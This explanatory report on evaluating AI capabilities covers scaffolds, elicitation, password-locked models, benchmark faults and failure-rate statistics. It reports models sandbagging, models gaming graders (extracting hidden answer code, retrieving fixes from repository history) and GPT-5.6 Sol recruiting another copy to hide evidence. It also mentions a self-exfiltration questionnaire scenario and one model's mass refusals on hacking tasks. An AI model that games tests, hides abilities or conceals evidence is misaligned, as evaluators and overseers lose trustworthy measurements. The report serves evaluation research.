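Since then, some researchers have found that light elicitation can leave much of a model's capability unused. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software repairs in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark with little elicitation, and 62.2% with a lot. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores on the same benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues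 point out that scaffolds have also become much more complex since 2023. Davidson and colleagues' estimate for agents is therefore out of date.

### Whether the scaffold still matters

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. For instance, scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its version of the test in February 2026, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists new scaffolds, environments and token limits in the same upgrade. Researchers have to hold everything else fixed to isolate the scaffold's effect.

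Starace set out to do that and registered his predictions in advance. He ran five models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each model attempted 139 questions up to three times with each of three scaffolds: ReAct; a design with a planner, an actor and a rater; and a design that writes a full plan before acting.

The largest gap was 28 percentage points, between Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the harder questions with ReAct (56%) and with the planner, actor and rater (84%). Opus, the most capable model in Anthropic's family, also had the family's widest gap on these questions. Starace had predicted the opposite, that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points.

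There are good reasons to discount the 28-point gap. Starace excluded attempts affected by a faulty connection to Anthropic's models, and most of these used the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had a web browser instead of the search tool the others had, and it lacked a text editor, so the comparison mixes the effect of the scaffold with the effect of the tools. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which a serious attacker would leave on.

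The two elaborate scaffolds had identical tools, so tools can't explain the differences between their scores. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86% when it planned first and 75% with the planner, actor and rater. Planning first was the best scaffold for Gemini on those questions, but it was the worst for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the easier ones, where Haiku scored 23% with it. A tester who used one scaffold for every model would have underestimated at least one of them.

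Small experiments can exaggerate how much a change in test setup affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 4 tasks out of 15. But when the researchers repeated one run with nothing changed, the score moved by 2 tasks.

METR reached a more reassuring result in February 2026. Readers had doubted its time horizons because it measured them with general-purpose scaffolds, while Anthropic and OpenAI had worked extensively on their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared their time horizons with those from its usual scaffolds. To allow for chance, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, which is no better than chance, and Codex did so in 14.5%.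 Quadrupling the budget barely changed the result for Claude Code.

The developers' agents may have been at a disadvantage. They are built for users who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also thought its adaptations of both agents were still rough, and that better prompts could improve them moderately.

Unlike Starace, METR compared good scaffolds with other good scaffolds, and found little to gain from switching. But a poor scaffold can reduce performance a lot. In METR's 2024 experiment, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. The best scaffold also depends on the model. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with a more elaborate design called Triframe. It is sensible to try more than one scaffold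 on practice tasks and keep the best for each model.

The scaffold seems to matter less when testers measure how a model tends to answer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six models questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, and 75.0% with a second copy of the model as critic.

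The third scaffold, which splits each question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered the figure to 68.6%. Gringras found that at least part of this drop occurred because most copies received their part without the multiple-choice options. When he kept the question format fixed and used a scaffold that showed every copy the whole question, the difference nearly disappeared. In the multiple-choice version, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold.

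These results are weak evidence about dangerous abilities. The questions need only one reply, so a scaffold has little to add, and in about three quarters of the ReAct runs the model never used a tool. The averages also cover large differences between models. With the scaffold that splits questions, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted flattery 16.8 points less often than without it, and Llama 4 resisted it 18.8 points more often. Gringras therefore recommends testing a model in each set-up people will use.

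### Models trained to hide an ability

Testers can compare elicitation methods with one another, but they normally don't know the model's true ability, so they can't tell how far short of it the best method falls. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and knew from the score with the password how much there was to recover.

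In programming and mathematics, where answers are long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama but often scored far below their level with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in a similar way, by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so a low score on those tests is weaker evidence that the model lacks those abilities.

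The researchers tried reinforcement learning for cases where testers can recognise a correct answer but can't produce one. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes in code. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating such a weak mathematician that it produced few correct answers to reward.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting. One team trained models to underperform on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify these models and recover their abilities. Prompting did not reliably recover them, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model. An intermediate method, which needs no training, is to write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue. This recovered part of a hidden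 ability in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one kind of locked problem often unlocked other kinds, even those with different passwords, but fine-tuning on a kind they had never locked was not very effective. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations of tasks on which a model was not underperforming also failed to restore its hidden abilities. If testers have no correct solutions to the dangerous task and train the model on harmless tasks instead, they may therefore miss an ability that it hides only on the dangerous one.

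Another difficulty is that fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones. Some models in Taylor and colleagues' study were not concealing any ability and still improved after training. In Greenblatt and colleagues' example of this distinction, a prompt that asks a model to act as a professional translator draws on what it already knows, while a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary supplies the knowledge. The distinction matters for a safety assessment only if attackers can't fine-tune the model themselves. If they can, an ability that takes an afternoon of training to add is as dangerous as one the model already had.

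These experiments probably make fine-tuning look more effective than it is, because researchers planted the hidden abilities. A password is a simple condition, and a model that underperforms for other reasons might do so under more complicated ones. The researchers had also trained the models to do well on the tasks, so good performance may have been unusually easy to restore. In a small experiment on an artificial task, models that had hidden an ability from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover it as models that had learned to hide it later, though they did eventually recover it. Redwood Research adds, in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, that researchers can only run such an experiment on an ability they already know how to bring out. The experiments therefore exclude abilities that nobody can bring out, which a safety assessment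 might miss.

### Good practice

METR's published guidelines for elicitation, like the AI Security Institute's practice, keep the tasks testers use to improve their methods (the development set) separate from the final test. If the model does much better on the development set than on the final test, the testers have probably fitted their methods to those tasks.

The guidelines then sort failures by how easily somebody could fix them:

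- Spurious failures come from something other than a lack of ability, such as a refusal, a crashed tool or a scaffold that cuts off the instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious remedy, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept.
- Trade-offs have an easy remedy that would do harm elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on one task, but the same habit may save it on another.

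Testers should correct every spurious failure, even during the final test. They can fix the fault and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. This is because the dangerous error in a rule-out claim is a score that is too low, and an attacker would repair a broken tool. For the same reason, METR treats it as a sign of manipulation if the testers' choices of which runs to exclude or repeat lower the total score. Real failures count as failures, but only after the testers have made an honest effort to overcome them on the development set.

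Finding spurious failures requires reading the transcripts. When METR compared its scaffolds with Codex and Claude Code, it found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Computing equipment can also cause failures that look like the model's. Anthropic's *Infrastructure noise* describes how a system with a strict memory limit can shut down an otherwise successful run when memory use briefly spikes. Warning signs include a low success rate on easy tasks and scores that vary widely between attempts at the same task.

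Testers also need to state the baseline against which they measure an improvement. In METR's 2024 experiment, the total gain was 33 points measured from the raw model but 8 measured from the released one. The AI Security Institute's checklist for elicitation experiments includes a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against test answers leaking into the training data. Its researchers also record methods that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. METR recommends checking the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are well known, and possibly on a password-locked one, which has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. There is little reason to trust a procedure to find unknown abilities if it can't recover one that was hidden deliberately.

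At the end, the testers should state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses from experience. It had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that failures fall into these groups.

### When elicitation bounds the risk

A test result is normally a lower bound. Redwood Research asks when it also sets an upper bound on what happens in use, and treats misuse by people separately from harm that a model might do on its own.

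When testing for misuse, the testers only have to outdo the attackers. Redwood gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. If somebody publishes a better scaffold, the red team can use it too.

The AI Security Institute compares attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing resources. All three affect which methods testers should use. A novice in biology might copy a clever prompt but be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, so a best-of-n score would overstate what the novice could do if an expert picked the best answer. A government's cyber unit can use every method, including fine-tuning if it has stolen the weights, so testers can't rule out danger from such a unit by using prompts alone.

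For harm a model might do on its own, Redwood argues that fine-tuning can bring testers close enough to the model's limit if the training penalises underperformance and actually removes it. The training may not remove it if the model can do something better than the people who write the demonstrations or grade the answers, or if the best strategy for a model is one no person would use. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so a model that learned to imitate the experts might do worse.

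Both arguments assume that the model and the methods for using it stay the same, but methods improve after the test, so the safety margin has to cover later improvements as well as the elicitation gap. With p(e) and T as before, let g be the gap on the day of the test and d what new methods will add before the next one. A rule-out claim then holds until the next test only if

p(e) + g + d < T.

Suppose a model scores 30% and the threshold is 50%. Better elicitation would leave the model below the threshold at 38% if it added 8 points, as in METR's experiment, but would raise it to 59% if it added 29, as in Pimpale and colleagues' study. Those figures come from different models and tasks, so a developer can't use either to decide what margin to use. METR suggests checking projections afterwards against what people actually got the model to do. The AI Security Institute hopes elicitation experiments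 can also help with forecasting, since what takes special effort today may indicate what later models will do.

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve, and can restrict access if the result is worrying. The margin then has to last only until the next test. With an open-weight model, the developer can still repeat the tests, but it can't take back the copies people have downloaded, so the margin has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as people use the model.

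Such improvements can be cheap. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so fine-tuning a model of that size would usually cost less than $500,000 and sometimes less than $5,000. A red team may be more capable than any single attacker, but Redwood Research doubts that any developer can assemble one that matches the entire machine-learning research community. Before publishing the weights, the developer of an open-weight model therefore has to forecast how far other people's methods will improve.

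## How the choice of tasks and scoring changes the result

Good elicitation brings out what a model can do on the tasks the testers chose. If those tasks only loosely resemble the danger, or the scoring program misreads the answers, the result can still greatly overstate or understate the danger.

### From exam questions to trials with people

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest indirect test of a dangerous ability. Testers can score thousands of answers automatically and repeat the test on every new model, and with so many questions, chance has little effect on the average. But many of these questions test only knowledge. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions between them. In four of the eight, more than 95% of the questions tested facts, definitions or similar knowledge. A hacker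 also has to notice a weakness, try an exploit and recover when it fails.

Asking more such questions adds less information than one might expect. When Berriche and colleagues compared ten models on the benchmarks' 23 tasks, a single factor accounted for 95% of the variation in scores, so a model that did well on one task generally did well on the others. This may partly reflect their choice of models, which ranged from small specialised ones to GPT-5.4, since large differences in general strength can hide finer ones.

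Questionnaires are a weak proxy for a model's propensities. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give the example of a model that is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the testers explain in a few sentences that the model's weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it will. An agent working inside a company would have to piece these facts together from emails, chat messages and files, think of copying itself unprompted, and then do it. Predicting the agent's behaviour from the questionnaire assumes that the model would make the same choice in both situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this assumption unsubstantiated, though they concede that the evidence against it is preliminary.

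In an agent task, such as a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to act. Scoring is still automatic, and testers can run a fairly large number of these tasks. In one study, UK AISI gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 6,390 attempts in all. But the model is told there is a flag to find, and a single task usually covers only a small part of an attack.

A simulated network, also called a cyber range, requires the model to link many steps, as a real intruder would. These tests use far fewer tasks, and AISI tested seven models on just two ranges. Each attempt is long and expensive, and with only two networks it is hard to know whether a good result depends on their particular layout. Testers can recover some information by counting the steps the model completed. If nobody defends the simulated network, the attack is easier than it would be against a company with a security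 team.

Only a trial with people measures uplift directly, because the result depends on whether users ask the right questions and understand the answers. It is also the slowest and most expensive test. Participants differ in skill and can't attempt the same task twice as beginners, which makes it hard to repeat trials, such as those with novices in biology laboratories, for every new model. Safety rules also require harmless substitutes for the dangerous work, so even these trials use a proxy.

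### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test can distinguish models only if their abilities fall within its range of difficulty. If the tasks are too hard, every model scores near zero (a floor effect), and testers may miss a good deal of progress. If they are too easy, every model scores near the maximum (a ceiling effect), and testers can't tell how much more the models could do.

Benchmarks for software repair have gone out of date quickly. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to open-source software, when the best score on the harder SWE-Bench Pro was only 23.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3% eight months later. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three models in September 2026 scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, according to Vals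 AI, a benchmarking company. The first model completed only three more of the 500 tasks than the second and four more than the third. Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models.

METR's time horizons have the same problem at the long end. Its suite has 228 tasks, but only 5 of them take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the length of the task. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

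P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If β is 1, the formula predicts that a model with an 11-hour horizon will succeed on 99.4% of four-minute tasks and a model with a 270-hour horizon on 99.98%, so even hundreds of short tasks would hardly separate the two. On 16-hour tasks, it predicts 41% and 94%. The long tasks therefore provide nearly all the useful evidence, but with only five of them, a single task changes the success rate by 20 points. METR can't quickly add more long tasks, because a skilled person may have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

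### How faults in the test software change the score

A published score depends on several pieces of software that format the prompt, run the model, find the answer in its output, mark it and calculate the average. Berriche and colleagues found 15 recurring faults in this software, some of which reduced a good score to near zero.

One of these faults affected Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, on a benchmark called RedSage-Bench:

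1. The benchmark's software had a stop sequence, a piece of text that ends the model's output as soon as it appears. Here it was a line break, which suits a model that answers immediately with a single letter.
2. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, and there was a line break in the reasoning before it reached an answer.
3. The software therefore cut off the output, and the scoring program had nothing to read.
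4. The program marked every empty answer as wrong, for a score of 0.0%.

Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, and deleted the reasoning before looking for the answer. Qwen3.6 then scored 85.9% on the same questions.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on another benchmark, SecEval, because it never received the questions. SecEval limits each answer to five tokens, but the Microsoft cloud service that ran the model requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The test software saved the error messages as answers, and the scoring program, which searched them for the letters A to D, occasionally found the right letter by accident. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

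Both false scores are below random guessing, which should have alerted anyone who looked at them. Guessing gives about 25% on questions with four options and one correct answer. Many SecEval questions have several correct answers, but picking one letter at random would still earn about 14%. Faults that remove only some of the correct answers are harder to notice.

Scoring software can also inflate a score. One benchmark divides the number of correct answers by the number of answers its software can read, instead of by the number of questions. On one of its tasks, the software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The benchmark's formula gives 100%, while dividing by all the questions gives 0.2%. Neither is a good estimate of what the model knows, since Gemma-4 scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues standardised the test.

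When Berriche and colleagues applied their standardised software to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. They don't claim that their version is the correct one for every purpose, and they studied only cybersecurity benchmarks. But similar faults occur in tests of agents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

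Testers can catch some of these faults by reproducing someone else's published results. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes such a check, in which the researchers reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4.

### Graders that reject correct work

In software repair tasks, hidden tests grade the model's code, so if the tests are wrong, the score is too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The company chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems.

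In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific details that a correct repair did not need. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that nobody had requested. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the instructions described only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

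Because OpenAI selected problems that a model had failed, its audit was more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. Its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro found both. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Software engineers who reviewed the same tasks counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the issue the engineers reported most often was that the tests let incomplete repairs pass.

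Broken tasks may help explain why larger token budgets barely raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro in AISI's experiments, because a larger budget doesn't help a model whose correct repair fails the test. A repair can also pass the test without being good enough to use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench.

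These errors matter beyond software engineering because OpenAI uses such benchmarks to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. If a test is too strict, a model may be closer to a capability threshold than its score suggests.

### Leaked answers

If OpenAI's audit is right, about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are nearly or entirely impossible to solve from the instructions. A model that solved only the others would score just under 84%. The leading model scored 97%, so it failed only about 15 problems and must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Stronger models may be better at guessing what the hidden tests require, but some have probably seen the answers.

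OpenAI has direct evidence that models have memorized solutions to some test problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the instructions did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of the original fixes, and in some cases the exact code. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks, then manually reviewed the ones it published.

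A model can also look up an answer during the test. Software projects keep a history of every change, and if testers leave the later history in place, the model can find the repair there. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks access to the internet when it runs SWE-bench Verified. These precautions prevent a model from looking up the answer, but testers need private tasks to prevent it from remembering the answer.

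Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs on SWE-Bench Pro and found that the model had retrieved the answer in 63% of them. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score would have fallen much further if the model had needed to look up all of those answers. Evidently, it could solve most of those problems without looking up the answer, or else it remembered the answers from training.

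### How scoring rules decide the result

Even with sound tasks and no software faults, testers have to decide what counts as success. Suppose a model succeeds in 70% of its attempts at every task, and testers give it five attempts at each. If one success is enough, it will pass 99.8% of the tasks. If all five attempts have to succeed, it will pass 17%. The first rule is appropriate for assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, and the second for a company that wants an agent to handle every customer correctly.

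Cheating makes the choice much harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, and it detected more of this than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

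| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not stated |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a figure of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

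Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated depends on an assumption. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which is unknown because it didn't try. Excluding them assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, but doing so removed METR's data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes assumes that finding a loophole is equivalent to doing the work.

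Cursor's figures allow a rough comparison of the three rules, because Cursor also measured the score with most cheating blocked. Opus 4.8 would have scored 32% if attempts with retrieved answers counted as failures, 71% if they were left out, and 87% if they counted as successes. It scored 73% with most cheating blocked, so leaving out those attempts came closest. This calculation assumes that the model retrieved no answers in the attempts it failed. Cursor's tasks were also short repairs, and plenty of attempts without retrieved answers were left to count. METR had few long tasks to begin with, so leaving out attempts with cheating gave it an interval too wide to use.

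Kirgis and colleagues discuss and reject the argument that cheating should count as a success because reaching the goal by an unexpected route is also an ability. They reply that a benchmark should predict behaviour elsewhere, and that a shortcut may stop working when the environment changes. This reply is good for ordinary software work but less convincing for cyber attacks, since a model that breaks into the grading system has shown some of the skill the testers are worried about. Counting cheating as failure is the riskiest choice for a rule-out claim, because it gives the lowest score.

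METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This may well be correct, but METR based its conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, rather than on the time-horizon test.

### What transcripts show, and what their readers miss

METR could compare the three rules only because it had looked at how the model reached its answers. Transcripts, or logs, record the instructions and the model's messages, tool use and results. Analysing them often changes what a success rate appears to mean.

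In its study of 6,390 attempts, UK AISI found that about 30% of the transcripts from one model were unusually long, at around 800 messages each. In these, 95% of the model's messages were variations on a refusal, which it usually entered in the tool for submitting flags. It used that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Measured only by success rate, these attempts would count as failed hacking. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused. AISI also found that one developer's reasoning models had barely used their reasoning mode, although it was set to high.

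Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to check a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline customers. An agent passes a task only if all five of its attempts succeed. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including contradictory rules and errors in the database. Removing those tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was almost guaranteed, because the researchers started with tasks that nearly every agent had failed. But they also checked each task by hand, and contradictory rules are a fault regardless of how agents score.

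GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar success rates, but the same transcripts showed that customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules.

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts in full, so *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling those most likely to contain problems: successes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts that hit a token limit or a tool error, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Many testers also have another model read the transcripts. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has used such tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations. AISI has reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

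A model that reads transcripts makes mistakes, and its instructions affect how many problems it reports. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which tests whether models exploit faulty tests, instructs the model reading the transcripts to answer "cheating" if it is unsure. This reduces missed cases but produces more false accusations. The choice of instructions could decide a result like METR's, where the treatment of cheating moved the estimate from 11 hours to more than 270.

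Model readers are also least reliable on the cases that most need checking. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to mark answers, and people agreed with it on all 80 decisions in a random sample. On 120 deliberately difficult cases, it was right 113 times. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) checked a sample of the transcripts that its model reader had flagged. This shows how many of the flags were correct, but to estimate how many problems the reader missed, people also have to read some of the transcripts it did not flag.

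Safety is harder to assess when a model hides its misbehaviour. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, but said it could become more concerned if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

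## How many trials a safety claim needs

Even a well-built test covers only a small sample of what a model will do once people use it. If testers see no failures in their trials, the true failure rate may be zero, or it may be just low enough that none appeared.

### What a clean run allows

Let p be the chance of a failure in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to keep every failure rate that would produce a clean run at least 5% of the time. The highest such rate, called the 95% upper bound, solves

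(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. The shortcut gives 15% and 6%, and becomes more accurate as n grows. Doctors have used it for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of zero complications or who haven't yet had a disastrous complication themselves.

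A thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million uses of the model would produce 30,000 failures. A developer needs about 30,000 clean trials to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to claim a rate below 1 in a million.

The number of trials depends on the confidence the developer wants. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers testing reinforcement-learning systems, calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to claim a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. With 95% confidence, it takes 59. Every observed failure raises the requirement. One failure in 1,000 trials moves the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 0.47%, and testers would need nearly 1,600 trials with only that one failure to bring it back to 0.3%.

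The 30,000 failures are the upper limit consistent with the test and should not be treated as a prediction. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in further calculations. It recommends combining the clean run with whatever else is known about the event, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions give different answers. After 1,000 clean trials, an analyst who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely would expect about 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 5,000. Drug regulators have a related problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the 3/n rule can make a side effect that nobody has seen look more common than it is, because a small study gives a high bound however safe the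 drug is.

How much evidence a run with no failures provides depends on how rare the failure would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, calculates this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Passing all 520 multiplies the odds that a model's failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but multiplies the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. A model that fails on one in 1,000 requests would pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

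### Trials that overlap or miss real use

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Test authors often write a few dozen templates and then vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as a first approximation, divides the number of trials n by a factor that grows with the overlap:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

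Here m is the number of variants per template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 40 templates of 25 variants each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 trials give as much information as about 294 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. If the variants always pass or fail together, the 1,000 trials give only as much information as 40 independent trials, and the bound is 7.2%.

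Testers therefore have to define a trial before counting how many they have run. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false positives when checking an evaluation procedure on 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. Counting each component separately under each set of conditions would have given 54 clean results and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper bases its formal claim on the 20 components.

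Published results can leave it unclear whether failures are counted per prompt or per response. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so it scored 1,640 responses but counted failures by prompt. Users receive individual responses, but Anthropic didn't publish enough information to calculate the failure rate per response.

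The rule also assumes the test inputs represent real use. If they don't, running more of the same trials won't help. Suppose 1% of real requests are in a language the testers left out, and the model fails on half of them. The overall failure rate is 0.5%, or 50,000 failures in 10 million uses, but a million trials without that language would detect none of them. The same problem arises if the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

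Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts from the test sets had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another but less than 0.06 to the real queries, where 1 means identical. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because test authors are trying to imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. But it means that a clean result on these sets puts no upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. Kaur also knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

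### One attempt or many

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a p = 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k = 50 independent attempts is about 64%. An ability that looks negligible in a table of average scores is therefore more likely than not to work at least once for someone who tries 50 times.

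The formula can give the wrong answer if testers apply it to an average over different tasks. A 2% average could mean that the model succeeds 2% of the time on every task, in which case it would have a 64% chance of solving any given task at least once in 50 attempts. It could also mean that the model always solves 2 tasks in 100 and never solves the other 98, in which case extra attempts would not lead it to solve any more tasks. Testers can tell these cases apart only by running the model several times on each task and reporting the results task by task.

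The average is the right figure when every use counts once, such as when measuring how often a model gives users dangerous medical advice. It is also right when a failed attempt ends the opportunity, as it may for an intruder who sets off an alarm. The best of k attempts, like the scoring rule that counts one success as enough, is appropriate when an attacker can easily retry and see what worked. For a rule-out claim about misuse, assessors should usually report both figures and state k, because the average alone doesn't show what an attacker can achieve by persisting. The best of k alone doesn't show how reliable the ability is. With 50 attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time scores 99.5%, almost the same as one that succeeds 50% of the time.

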